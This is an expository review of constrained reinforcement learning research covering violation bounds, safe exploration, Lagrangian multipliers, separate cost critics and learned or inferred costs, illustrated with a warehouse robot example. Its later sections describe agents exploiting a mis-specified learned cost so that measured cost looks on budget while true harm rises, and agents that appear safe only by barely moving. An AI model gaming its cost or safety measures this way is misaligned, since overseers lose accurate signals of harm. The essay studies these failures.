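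Some agents never get back under the budget. Eckel and colleagues built a simple task, Circle2D, in which the agent starts to the right of a circular no-go region. It earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre. The best safe route leads around the region to a corridor on the far side. On the three levels where the agent could enter the region, agents trained with TRPO-Lagrangian went straight through it and finished with a cost of 9.0 to 9.4, against a limit of 5.

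Its EMCC was nevertheless low, at around 0.2 for most of training, because the agent spent only about nine consecutive steps of each 50-step episode in the region (9/50 = 0.18). A low and steady EMCC can mean that the agent has settled on an unsafe route and stopped exploring, so researchers need to read it together with the cost.

### Two ways to count violations

Theorists who study violations during training add up the excess over all K episodes, and they do this in two ways:

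net excess = Σ_k (J_c(π_k) − d)

total excess = Σ_k max(0, J_c(π_k) − d)

Net excess lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, while total excess counts only the unsafe ones. Many papers call net excess weak violation and total excess strong violation. In the two-route cycle, one round in every four is 3 over budget and the other three are each 1 under, so over 400 rounds the net excess is zero and the total excess is 300.

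Net excess is a reasonable measure for a resource such as fuel, because the agent can save it now and use it later. Brantley and colleagues study such a case, where one budget covers consumption over the whole learning process. Net excess makes little sense for injuries. Müller and colleagues point out that driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for a crash in the previous one.

Even total excess uses each policy's expected cost, so it leaves out rare severe episodes if the policy's average cost is within budget. The violation rate in Zhang and colleagues' study would include those episodes.

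### Guarantees on total excess

Efroni and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, proved results of both kinds. One of their algorithms estimates the environment's probabilities from experience and chooses a policy before each episode by solving a linear programme over occupancy measures. Over K episodes, its total excess grows no faster than √K, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. This is possible because each policy is within budget according to the current estimates, so its real excess cannot be larger than the error in those estimates.

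Solving a new linear programme for each episode is slow in large problems. Efroni and colleagues also developed faster Lagrangian algorithms, but could bound only their net excess. They left open whether any Lagrangian method with efficient policy updates could bound the total excess.

Müller and colleagues found the first that could. Their algorithm gives the policy a small bonus for keeping its choices random, and it shrinks the multiplier slightly before each update:

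λ ← (1 − η·τ)·λ + η·(J_c − d).

In the spring equation, this shrinkage acts as friction, so the oscillations die out, but it leaves a small permanent error. At rest, the excess cost must equal τ·λ to offset the shrinkage, so with τ = 0.1 the warehouse robot would settle about 0.1 over budget. The algorithm therefore uses a smaller τ for longer runs. The theorem sets τ to K^(−1/7) for a run of K episodes, which falls to 0.1 only at ten million episodes.

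The resulting bound on total excess grows as K^0.93. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) improved this to √K, also without using linear programmes.

| Algorithm | Bound on total excess | Episodes needed to halve the average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programme | √K | 4 times as many |
| Müller and colleagues, Lagrangian | K^0.93 | About 20,000 times as many |
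| Stradi and colleagues, Lagrangian | √K | 4 times as many |

These are worst-case limits. In their simulations, Müller and colleagues chose the settings by hand and got better results than the theorem promises.

Stradi and colleagues' multiplier is zero if the current policy appears to be within budget and (L + 1)/ρ otherwise, where L is the length of an episode and ρ is the margin by which the safest policy stays below its budget. With 1,000-step episodes and a margin of 5, the higher value is about 200. This penalizes excess cost but gives the agent no credit for being far under budget. The policy update comes from a method designed for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes, so it can handle the multiplier's jumps between values. But the designer has to supply ρ, which is rarely known before training.

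Papers from 2026 extend these results. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) modifies an algorithm that bounds net excess so that the multiplier update accumulates only positive excesses. In the two-route cycle, that change alone would leave λ at 1.25 after round 4. The total excess would stop at 12, but the robot would take the slow route for ever and earn 6 instead of 7. The paper also changes the policy update and proves bounds on both lost reward and excess. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) uses a safety margin that starts large and shrinks during training, so the total excess hardly grows with the number of episodes.

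*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) still uses the less strict count, which adds up the excess before discarding negative values, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. A low total excess also does not guarantee a good final policy, as *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out. Müller and colleagues' proof does cover the final policy.

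### Staying within the budget from the first episode

All these bounds allow some violations. An agent can avoid violations entirely only if it has a policy already known to be within budget and treats the cost of anything uncertain as higher than the estimate from its data.

Suppose the warehouse robot's slow route has a known cost of 1, and its fast route has averaged a cost of 5 over N trips, with a margin of error of 6/√N. An optimistic program subtracts this margin from the average, and a cautious one adds it. Each then sends the robot on the fast route as often as its estimate allows under the budget of 2.

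| Fast trips so far | Optimistic: share of fast trips, true cost | Cautious: share of fast trips, true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100%, 5.00 | 14%, 1.57 |
| 16 | 40%, 2.60 | 18%, 1.73 |
| 100 | 29%, 2.18 | 22%, 1.87 |

Both programs approach the 25 per cent mixture, but the optimistic one exceeds the budget throughout, while the cautious one stays under it and earns less reward in the meantime. The cautious program also works only if the cost of the slow route is known. If both routes were equally uncertain, it could not accept any policy.

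*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same caution to gradual policy updates. After each round, the program computes a lower confidence bound on how far the policy is below each budget, and the next update may use at most half of that margin. If the measured margin is 8 but the lower bound is 6, the next update can reduce the margin by at most 3. A barrier term pushes the policy away from any budget it approaches. The proof covers every policy the agent tries, including the slightly altered versions used to estimate which changes would help.

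That guarantee can fail with a small probability, which grows with the number of updates. It also covers the first policy, so that policy must already be within every budget. An agent trained from human feedback usually starts from a pretrained policy, which might meet this condition, but someone would have to check.

Without a known safe policy, an agent can try to confine its violations to an initial phase. The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first explores to estimate the environment and the costs, and its total excess over the budget in this phase has a fixed upper limit. With high probability, every policy it later uses for exploration and the policy it finally returns are within budget. The bound on the length of the first phase grows with the square of the number of states and the fourth power of the episode length, so the guarantee is useful mainly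 for small problems.

### Learning without repeating the harm

Ray and colleagues argue that an agent with no model of its environment and no replay of old data, such as one trained with PPO, has to keep experiencing unsafe events. It discards its data after each round of updates, so after a round with no unsafe steps it has no examples of what to avoid. The multiplier also falls during such a round, which gives the reward more influence relative to the cost.

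The two-phase algorithm fits this argument because its agent keeps what it has learned about harm in a model and can plan to avoid it. Replay seems to help less, since DDPG and TD3 store past experience but exceeded the budget on CarButton more often than PPO did. Replay can let the agent train on a past collision again, but the critic must still estimate the danger of similar states correctly.

An agent can also take unsafe steps without exceeding the budget. When Zhang and colleagues trained a legged robot to move around the circular track using PPO with ADRC, no training episode went over budget in any of the five runs. The average cost was 3.2, so the agent still took unsafe steps it could learn from. This is a favourable case, because even the plain Lagrangian method exceeded the budget in only 14 per cent of episodes on this task. A robot that barely moves would also have a low cost.

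The agent can also learn from warnings that come before any harm, such as CPO's cost shaping or the drone filter's penalty for each correction, if the designer can provide them.

Ray and colleagues' argument is stronger when the budget is zero and there are no such warnings. Every unsafe step is then a violation, so an agent that learns about danger only from the cost signal can learn about it only by committing violations.

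## Does a separate cost make harms count for more with the agent?

Ray and colleagues argue for a separate cost by raising two objections to fixed penalties. First, a designer who will accept two collisions per episode cannot calculate which penalty weight would produce that rate, and has to train an agent to test each weight. Second, even a weight that produces a careful agent by the end of training does not ensure that the agent is careful while it learns.

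Ray and colleagues also conjecture that agents will meet safety requirements more robustly if designers put the "do"s of their instructions into the reward and the "don't"s into constraints. They reason that learning algorithms tend to need less data when they exploit the structure of a problem. Zhang and colleagues, who developed FOCOPS, claim that a single reward is often not enough to motivate an agent to avoid harm.

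Their explanation supports only a narrower claim. Like Ray and colleagues, they warn that a penalty can be too heavy or too light and that the right weight is hard to find. That doesn't show that an agent responds more strongly to a separate cost than to a penalty of the same weight. Their main experiments don't test this, because they compare FOCOPS with CPO and two Lagrangian methods but not with a fixed penalty.

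Whether harm counts for more depends on what "counts for more" means. It could mean that the policy update gives cost a larger weight relative to reward, that the critic estimates future harm more accurately or earlier, or that the agent does less harm while earning the same reward.

### Weight in the policy update

A separate cost does not by itself give harms more weight. With exact critics, PPO-Lagrangian's update is equivalent to the update for a combined reward, so an agent with λ held at 2 would learn the same thing from the same data as an agent with a fixed penalty of 2.

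The weight on harm changes when the program adjusts λ. Ray and colleagues object to single rewards that stay fixed throughout training, which is consistent with this. In the two-route problem, the adjustment can make harm count for more or less than it would under a fixed penalty.

| Case | Fixed penalty of 2 | λ ends up near | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, budget of 2 | Always slow, cost 1 | 1 | A quarter fast, average cost 2 |
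| Rewards ten times as large, budget of 2 | Always fast, cost 5 | 10 | A quarter fast, average cost 2 |
| Original rewards, budget of 6 | Always slow, cost 1 | 0 | Always fast, cost 5 |

In the second case, the fast route earns 100 and the slow one 60. A penalty of 2 per unit of cost reduces these to 90 and 58, so the robot always takes the fast route and goes well over budget. A Lagrangian method keeps raising λ until the routes are equally attractive, which happens at 40/4 = 10. After that, the robot meets its budget on average, just as it did with the smaller rewards. But with a step size of 0.1 and a starting value of 0.05, λ takes 34 rounds to pass this point, compared with four in the first case, and the robot is over budget in all 34.

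In the third case, the separate cost makes harms count for less than the fixed penalty does. The fast route costs 5, which is within the budget of 6, so λ falls to zero and the agent learns from reward alone. The fixed penalty still applies to every unit of cost and keeps the robot on the slow route.

When the budget is slack, the agent may cause harm that it could avoid without losing any reward. Suppose the warehouse opens a third route that earns 10, like the fast one, but has an expected cost of only 1. With λ at zero, the agent has no reason to prefer it to the fast route. Any positive fixed penalty would make the third route the best choice.

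Ray and colleagues would reply that safety requirements saturate, so a weight of zero below the budget is correct. But their cost rate doesn't fit this reply very well, because it also counts cost within the budget. They defend the cost rate by arguing that equal costs carry equal risk. If so, the third route is safer than the fast one whatever the budget is.

A designer who agrees could lower the budget or set a small positive minimum for λ. With a minimum of 0.1, the agent would choose the third route over the fast one (9.9 against 9.5). If the third route were closed, it would still choose the fast route over the slow one (9.5 against 5.9).

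The objection about safety during training also applies to adjustable penalties. A fixed penalty of 2 favours the slow route from the first update, but a multiplier that starts near zero does not. Ray and colleagues say that constraints solve this problem if the agent also satisfies them while it explores. Safety during training depends mostly on that condition, which an ordinary Lagrangian method does not meet.

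Separate signals do make one useful change to the update possible. Spoor and colleagues used the rescaling that Stooke and colleagues introduced, in which the update direction is

(1 − u)·∇J_r − u·β·∇J_c, with u = λ/(1 + λ) and β = ‖∇J_r‖/‖∇J_c‖.

The factor β scales the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so even a fixed λ gives cost the same relative weight when the scale of the rewards changes. This requires a separate cost gradient, which an agent trained on a combined reward does not provide.

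The rescaling may have a disadvantage when the agent is already nearly safe. The true cost gradient is then likely to be small, and the program scales it up to full length, along with any noise it contains.

### Estimates in the critic

A designer can split a combined reward into parts, train a critic for each part and add their estimates. Exact critics give the same total either way, so separate critics can change what the agent learns only if the estimates contain errors or the program trains them by different rules.

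Errors in a critic's predictions could well matter. If an episode earns a reward of 3,000 and the weight on cost, λ, is 1, using up a cost budget of 25 changes the combined return by less than 1 per cent. A single critic could miss this change and still have a small overall error, whereas a critic trained only on cost would have nothing else to predict. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to train agents with the same λ that differ only in having one critic or two. The experiments below also change several other things.

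Elfwing and Seymour took the second approach, a different learning rule for harm. In *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots* (2017), they start from evidence that the brain has a separate system for punishment and ask whether a robot would have any computational reason to copy it. Their algorithm, MaxPain, modifies Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will act as well as possible afterwards. MaxPain learns a second estimate, for pain, by assuming that the agent will act as badly as possible:

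Q_r(s, a) ← r + γ·max over a′ of Q_r(s′, a′)

Q_p(s, a) ← p + γ·max over a′ of Q_p(s′, a′).

Here p is the size of the punishment, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The agent then scales and combines the two estimates to choose actions.

Suppose a robot can move onto a ledge, from which it can either return safely or step off and suffer a harm of 10. With γ = 0.9, the three kinds of critic estimate the harm of moving onto the ledge as follows.

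| Critic | Assumption about the next action | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on a combined reward | The robot returns safely | 0 |
| Ordinary cost critic | The robot steps off 1% of the time, as its current policy does | 0.09 |
| MaxPain | The robot steps off | 9 |

Here a separate estimate does make harm count for more. It allows future harm to be estimated under a worst-case assumption while future reward is estimated under a best-case one, which a single critic cannot do. But the extra caution comes from the worst-case assumption. PPO-Lagrangian's cost critic estimates harm under the current policy, so it does not add this caution.

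A separate cost risks making the agent too cautious, since a robot in a busy warehouse, for example, could do something harmful from almost anywhere. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* examines this problem with simulated agents that add a fear system to ordinary reward learning. When fear had a constant weight of 0.5, the agents behaved rigidly and learned less about where the reward was. When the weight could change, they found the goal efficiently. The same pattern appeared in several grid worlds, including one with a moving predator and one based on Elfwing and Seymour's maze. This is an argument for an adjustable weight, much like the argument for an adjustable multiplier.

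*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* also suggests a reason to keep losses separate. In a single signal, later gains can offset early losses, but an animal or a robot destroyed by the early losses never receives those gains. The paper proposes that a separate punishment system could set a bound on losses, which is similar to a budget.

Later versions of MaxPain also keep the experience separate. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) describes an agent with a goal-reaching policy and a pain-seeking policy. A classifier uses the ratio of the two policies' probabilities to sort experience into two stores, one for training the reward estimate and one for the punishment estimate. This could help when harm is rare, because a few collisions would not get lost among thousands of uneventful steps. The method steered a simulated robot through mazes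 better than competing methods did, but this does not show how much of the improvement came from the separate stores.

Separate estimates can also help the agent with its task rather than make it safer. Takumi Aotani describes such a case in *報酬と罰を考慮した安全な強化学習* ("Safe reinforcement learning that considers reward and punishment"), in which a robot had to learn to push an object. An ordinary actor-critic agent emphasized safety so much that it never learned the task. Another agent had separate value functions for reward and punishment, and combined them in a way that accounted for the immediate reward and punishment. It learned to push the object and was about as safe.

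### Turning the cost estimate back into a reward

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, use a separate cost critic but train the policy on a single reward. At each step, their program adds the cost so far in the episode to the critic's estimate of future cost. It then multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on this total, C. With their settings and a budget of 25, the factor is very nearly

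1 − 3^(C − 25).

| Expected total cost C | Factor on the reward |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.996 |
| 24 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0 |
| 26 | −2 |
| 27 | −8 |

When the agent expects to stay well below the cost budget, it learns almost entirely from the original reward, but if it expects to go just over, a reward of 1 becomes a heavy penalty. How much harm counts therefore depends on how much of the budget the agent expects to use. Unlike with an ordinary multiplier, this can change from one step to the next.

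Because the method multiplies the reward by a factor, a robot that hits something on a step when it earns no reward receives no direct penalty. A negative reward would become a bonus once the expected cost exceeded the budget. Zhang and Guo describe the factor as a good approximation to a large penalty when the original reward is positive, and the method seems to depend on the reward being positive.

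In tests on six Safety Gym tasks, with three runs each, the method earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on every task, while both kept cost roughly at the budget. Removing the part of the policy gradient that passes through the cost critic made reward rise more slowly and vary more between runs. The method also starts training with double the budget and tightens it over the first 50 rounds. When only this schedule was removed, the agent sometimes failed to learn a good policy. These changes affected reward much more than cost.

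So the agent gained reward without doing noticeably less harm. That is useful, but it does not show that a separate critic makes an agent more averse to harm. The comparison also does not include a fixed-penalty method, and PPO-Lagrangian did not start with the looser budget.

### A test of advance warning

If harm is salient to an agent, it should affect the agent before a collision, not only afterwards. In most driving simulations, cost is zero until contact. A cost critic can learn to predict the collision from earlier states, but the multiplier changes only after the program has collected whole episodes.

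Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried to provide an earlier signal. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, to judge pictures of the road during training. The driving policy never received the pictures. Scores for descriptions of good driving added a small bonus to the reward, while those for descriptions of danger, such as a car about to hit a barrier, went into PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier update.

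The danger scores had almost no influence on the multiplier, λ. Across 8,572 recorded updates, the scores never contributed more than 0.005, while the typical gap between cost and budget was about 15. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated the updates without the scores, λ changed by at most 0.00036 in any run.

A larger weight would not have solved the whole problem. The program averages the danger scores over all the episodes in a round of 20,000 steps, which discards their timing. Even a perfect collision detector would only have the same effect as changing the budget slightly. With Tetteh and Fleming's settings and average scores, the change was equivalent to tightening the budget by 0.0012 units.

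The individual scores gave no warning of contact either. On a racing track, Tetteh and Fleming measured how often a randomly chosen moment shortly before contact scored higher than a randomly chosen moment with no contact coming, using windows from 1 to 40 steps. A score unrelated to contact would give a figure of about 50 per cent. In all 96 comparisons the figure was between 15 and 50 per cent, so the scores, including those for danger, tended to be lower before contact.

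The effect on safety varied with the driving task. A catastrophe here is an episode whose cost is more than four times the budget.

| Environment | Catastrophes with PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP signals added |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive, hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, car | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The improvement on the hard setting is probably real, since the run with CLIP had fewer catastrophes in nine of ten matched pairs. But the danger scores cannot explain it, because they barely affected the multiplier. The main remaining difference is the bonus for good driving, which is part of the reward. Some of the agents may also have become less active, since 28.6 per cent of episodes with CLIP had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2 per cent without it.

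On the racing track, a low cost was a misleading sign of safety. None of the agents completed even the first of the seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. Across the groups of agents, cost rose almost exactly in line with distance travelled, so the agents with the lowest costs were mostly the ones that moved least.

Tetteh and Fleming tested the timing of CLIP's scores, not that of the cost critic's estimates, which might well rise before a collision. Neither they nor the other researchers discussed above looked inside a trained policy to see whether it represents cost separately from reward. One test would be whether future cost can be predicted from the policy network's internal activity, and whether this works better for agents with a separate cost than for agents with a combined reward that behave equally well. Without such a test, there is no direct evidence that a constrained agent represents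 harm as distinct from low reward.

### Fixed and adjustable weights compared

The early comparisons of behaviour favoured adjustable weights, but they tested few fixed ones. The fixed weights in the RCPO experiments were at least a thousandfold apart, and CRAX used one weight for every task. Ray and colleagues cite the CPO and safety-layer papers, among others, for problems with fixed penalties, but the safety-layer experiments tried only one penalty size in each domain.

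Spoor and colleagues carried out a much more thorough comparison, using eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In four of them, the Point robot has to circle, reach goals, press buttons or push a box. In the other four, a hopper, walker, half-cheetah or ant has to run under a speed limit. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, with ten runs of 35 million steps for each multiplier.

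They used the results to plot the reward agents earned at each level of cost. They also estimated, for two budgets per task, which fixed multiplier would bring the cost to the budget. They then trained new agents with that multiplier and compared them with agents whose multiplier was adjusted by the ordinary Lagrangian rule or a PID rule. The whole experiment took 2,480 runs.

The best fixed multiplier depended heavily on the task and the budget. With a budget of 25, it was 0.73 for pushing a box and 4.33 for pressing buttons. With a budget of 10, these rose to 2.24 and 7.95. This supports Ray and colleagues' first objection, since nobody could have derived these numbers from the budget alone. The spread is more striking because rescaling the gradients already removes differences in the units of reward and cost.

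Each cell of the next table gives reward and then cost, averaged over the last 5 per cent of training.

| Task and budget | Fixed multiplier | Ordinary Lagrangian | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 25 | 45.2, 4.8 | 41.8, 19.9 | 46.1, 23.4 |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8, 8.5 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5 |
| Walker, 25 | 2669, 3.0 | 3128, 22.6 | 3132, 29.8 |
| Half-cheetah, 400 | 4089, 284 | 2940, 315 | 3366, 387 |

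No rule was best throughout. The ordinary Lagrangian rule had the highest reward of the rules that stayed within budget in 7 of the 16 combinations of task and budget, PID did in 6, and the fixed multiplier did in 2. All three exceeded the budget in the remaining combination. The walker task was the only one where the same rule did best at both budgets.

The ordinary rule also met the budget most often, in 12 combinations, compared with 9 each for PID and the fixed multiplier. Small differences between these counts mean little, because even a narrow miss, such as a cost of 25.4, counts as a failure. But some misses were large. PID had a cost of 27.5 on the Goal task against a budget of 10, and the ant with a fixed multiplier had a cost of 506 against a budget of 400.

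Fixed multipliers produced costs both above and below the budget. On the Circle task, the multiplier chosen for a budget of 25 gave a cost of 4.8. Spoor and colleagues attribute such gaps to the smoothing they applied to their curves. Another possible cause, based on Szepesvári's argument, is that even a carefully chosen fixed weight may not single out a policy whose cost is at the budget. Unlike a fixed multiplier, an adjustable one can change to correct for drift in the cost.

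Results also varied a lot between runs. For the half-cheetah with a budget of 400, the fixed multiplier's average cost was 284, but the standard deviation was 428. A rule that meets the budget on average can therefore produce individual agents that far exceed it, whether or not the multiplier adjusts.

The comparison is limited because Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, without a derivative term, and a better-tuned controller might have won more often. They also used PPO for all the main results, and a smaller test with SAC gave a different curve on the Circle task.

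More importantly for the question of salience, the agents with fixed multipliers also had separate critics and separate, rescaled gradients. Their effective weight on cost, λ·β, was not constant either, because β changes during training. The experiment shows the effect of adjusting λ, but not the effect of separating cost from reward. An agent trained directly on r − w·c might do worse than these agents, or about as well.

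### Tuning effort and safety

The curves help to distinguish better safety from easier tuning. A method improves safety if its agents do less harm for the same reward than agents on the fixed-multiplier curve do. It saves tuning if it finds a suitable point on the curve without a long search. Spoor and colleagues found that agents with adjustable multipliers mostly ended up close to the curve, so on these tasks the adjustment mainly helped to select a trade-off and did little to improve the trade-offs available.

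That saving can be large. The sweep over fixed multipliers took 250 runs per task, at about 23 processor-core hours per run, while each adjustable rule took ten runs per budget. However, a designer could search with fewer runs than the full sweep, because cost fell as the multiplier rose on all eight tasks. They could try a value in the middle of the range, discard the half that cannot contain the right multiplier, and repeat. With 25 candidate values, this takes about five trials, although noisy results would mean several runs per trial.

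Adjustable methods have their own settings, which may be easier to choose. Zhang and colleagues tested this for FOCOPS by varying the largest value that the multiplier could take. Removing the limit reduced performance by only 0.3 per cent on average compared with the best limit. Changing τ, which controls the size of each policy update, reduced it by 7.4 per cent on average. Stooke and colleagues found in their experiments that a badly chosen step size can still cause oscillations.

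The designer also has to choose the budget, and Spoor and colleagues show that the same budget can be strict in one task and loose in another. On the Circle task, reward fell steeply as the allowed cost dropped below about 20, but hardly rose as the allowed cost increased above that. On the Button task, reward changed fairly steadily with the allowed cost. A budget of 25 is easier to understand than a weight of 4.33, but its effect on reward is just as hard to predict before training.

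The saving grows with the number of requirements. If a designer wants to try 25 weights for each cost, two costs need 625 combinations and three need 15,625. Repeated halving is no longer simple either, because changing one weight affects the other costs. Roy, Girgis and colleagues base their main argument on this problem in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*. They train video game characters, for which designers keep adding behavioral requirements, and find that engineering a single reward scales badly with the number of requirements.

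They record each requirement as an indicator cost, which makes the budget easy to interpret. With γ = 0.99, a discounted cost of 1 means that the character breaks the rule about 1 per cent of the time, with early steps counting for more. The program then finds the multipliers. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which includes the full article, presents the main benefit as less work for the people who specify behaviour. The requirements need not all concern harm.

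*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) extends the recommendation beyond reinforcement learning to deep learning as a whole, including work on fair classifiers and on sparse neural networks, which have few active connections. One of the papers it cites is subtitled *How I Learned to Stop Tuning Penalties and Love Constraints*. This complaint is again about tuning, and it applies to networks that never explore an environment or risk hurting anyone.

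Roy and colleagues also had to keep constraints from counting for too much. With several multipliers, the reward's share of the update is 1/(1 + Σλ), so three multipliers of 3 leave it with only 10 per cent. An agent may then satisfy every constraint by doing very little. They therefore make success at the task a constraint too. While the agent is failing to meet its constraints, the program applies the success constraint's multiplier to the main reward, so the reward gains weight in the same way as the costs.

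## Learned costs, mistaken costs and language models

In most of the experiments described so far, a simulator recorded every collision correctly. A real warehouse has no such perfect signal, and harmful advice from a language model is much harder to detect than a collision. Ray and colleagues discuss an objection based on this difficulty, which is that constraints only move the alignment problem around. Alignment is the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends, and a designer can fail at it by writing a reward that leaves out something important. Constrained reinforcement learning still needs a reward, and usually a cost as well, and either can contain the same kind of mistake.

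Ray and colleagues reply that nobody has to write the cost by hand. Researchers already learn rewards from human data, such as people's choices between two behaviours, and they can learn costs with the same techniques. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that a learned cost will transfer between tasks better than a learned reward. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building.

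The first reply leaves much of the objection unanswered, since a learned cost can be wrong too. Experiments can test the second, which may hold for a rule as people state it but fail for a neural network that has to recognise a blow from a particular robot's sensor readings.

### Reusing a safety critic

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, tested a version of this conjecture with a method called SQRL. The robot first practises an easier task in a setting where failures do little damage, such as a simulation. The only safety information is a label I(s), which is 1 if state s is a failure, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise. From these labels the program learns a safety critic,

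Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s))·γ_safe·E[Q_safe(s′, a′)],

which estimates the discounted probability that the robot will fail after taking action a in state s.

The robot then learns a harder task. At each step, the program samples several actions and discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold ε. If all of them are above it, the robot takes the least risky one. The program also uses a Lagrange multiplier to train the policy to propose actions below the threshold.

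The critic's estimate of an action's danger depends on what the robot does next. In data from a reckless policy, even a careful step looks dangerous, because a fall often follows it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on episodes in which the critic was already filtering the robot's actions.

In one test, a four-legged robot practised running at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning the faster speed, and an agent without the safety critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell into the lava 1 per cent of the time. A simulated hand that had to turn a cube further than it had in practice dropped the cube less often with the safety critic than with any other method tested. However, an unconstrained agent did better at turning the cube,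 and Srinivasan and colleagues concede that their agent could be too cautious on this task.

These results support only a narrow form of the conjecture, because the robot and the type of failure stayed the same and the new task was a harder version of the old one. The method also worked when the robot's feet had more friction than during practice, but that is still far from showing that it works on any task.

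The theoretical guarantee needs stronger assumptions. The critic must be exact, a safe action must always exist, and the practice data must cover every state and action that the robot meets later. The last condition is hard to meet because a new task tends to lead to new states. Because the critic discounts future failures, an action that makes a distant failure certain can still pass the threshold.

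### Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning uses the behaviour of an expert who already respects the rules to infer what is forbidden. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but a lion is sitting on it, so the expert always takes the upper one. A program given the reward but no information about the lion can infer from the expert's choices that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

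Their program learns a network ζ(s, a), which should be close to 1 for permitted actions and close to 0 for forbidden ones. The cost is 1 − ζ. The program repeats two steps:

1. It trains an agent to maximise the known reward while keeping this cost below a very small budget, using the Lagrangian method of Tessler and colleagues.
2. It raises ζ for what the expert did and lowers it for what the agent did. An extra term favours values near 1, so that the program forbids as little as possible.

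Anwar and colleagues tested this on a simulated ant that earned reward for moving away from its starting point. Moving backwards was easier, but the true rule forbade going more than 3 units back. The ant learned to obey the rule and earned about as much as the expert.

Anwar and colleagues then applied the learned constraint to an ant with two disabled legs and to the simple Point robot, which earned reward for circling. Both robots matched an expert. Costs learned by two other methods also prevented every violation, but those agents earned less reward than agents with no constraint, apparently because the learned costs were too restrictive. Violation counts alone would not have distinguished the three learned costs.

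This is better evidence for the conjecture, because both the body and the task changed. But the rule was simple, and the researchers helped it transfer by retraining the constraint using only the ant's position, since most of the ant's sensor readings don't exist for the Point robot. A rule against striking people would also need inputs that mean the same thing for every robot, and those would be harder to choose.

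*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more basic limit on transfer. An expert who drives through a forest without hitting a tree also never enters a state from which a crash is unavoidable, such as heading for a nearby tree at full speed. The demonstrations are therefore consistent with a rule that forbids only the crash and with one that also forbids the states that inevitably lead to it. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the larger set, which includes those states.

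The larger set depends on how well the demonstrator's vehicle can brake and steer. At 2 metres per second, a forklift that slows by 0.5 metres per second every second needs 4 metres to stop, while a robot that brakes four times as hard needs 1 metre. A constraint learned from the forklift would make the robot start braking 4 metres from a wall. A constraint learned from a vehicle that can stop almost instantly covers little more than the wall itself. It also suits a vehicle that brakes less sharply, as long as training teaches that vehicle to brake early enough.

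Qadri and colleagues checked this with two simulated cars avoiding a round obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations. The constraint learned from the less agile car covered a larger area, as the theory predicts. They suggest learning from several vehicles and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids.

Their proof assumes that the expert sometimes visits every safe state. In practice, an expert may avoid a corridor because it is dangerous or because there is no reason to go there, and the program may forbid it in either case. Demonstrations of many tasks reduce this problem.

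*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) describes a robot that learned to avoid four cups and still avoided them when its starting points and goals changed. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports that earlier methods were unreliable on Safety Gymnasium. One was unsafe when the Point robot had to reach goals, and another failed when a car had to push a box. SafeQIL, the method the paper introduces, was the only one to rank well on every task.

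All these methods need someone to separate the task from the safety rule in advance. As *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out, inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually assumes that the task reward is known, and methods that learn from human judgements need separate labels for each objective. Ordinary human preferences mix several goals, and the goals aren't labelled.

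### How a learned cost goes wrong

A learned cost can leave out a kind of harm that nobody labelled. It can also be wrong about states unlike those in its training data. Both errors get worse when an agent trains against the cost, because the agent moves towards states that earn reward at a low learned cost, including states where that cost is too low.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a third route, through a loading bay where the cost model has no training data.

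| Route | Reward | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Slow | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Loading bay | 9 | 8 | 0.5 |

With a budget of 2 on the learned cost, the best policy takes the loading bay two thirds of the time and the fast route one third. Its learned cost is exactly 2, but its true cost is 7. Without the constraint, the robot would always take the fast route, at a true cost of 5, so the constraint makes the robot more dangerous in this example.

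Nothing in the training record would reveal this. The measured cost is on budget, and the multiplier settles at about 0.22, down from 1 before the loading bay opened, so the robot appears to have found an easy way to be safe. If the robot chose routes at random, the true cost would be 2.5 above the measured cost, and training doubles this error to 5.

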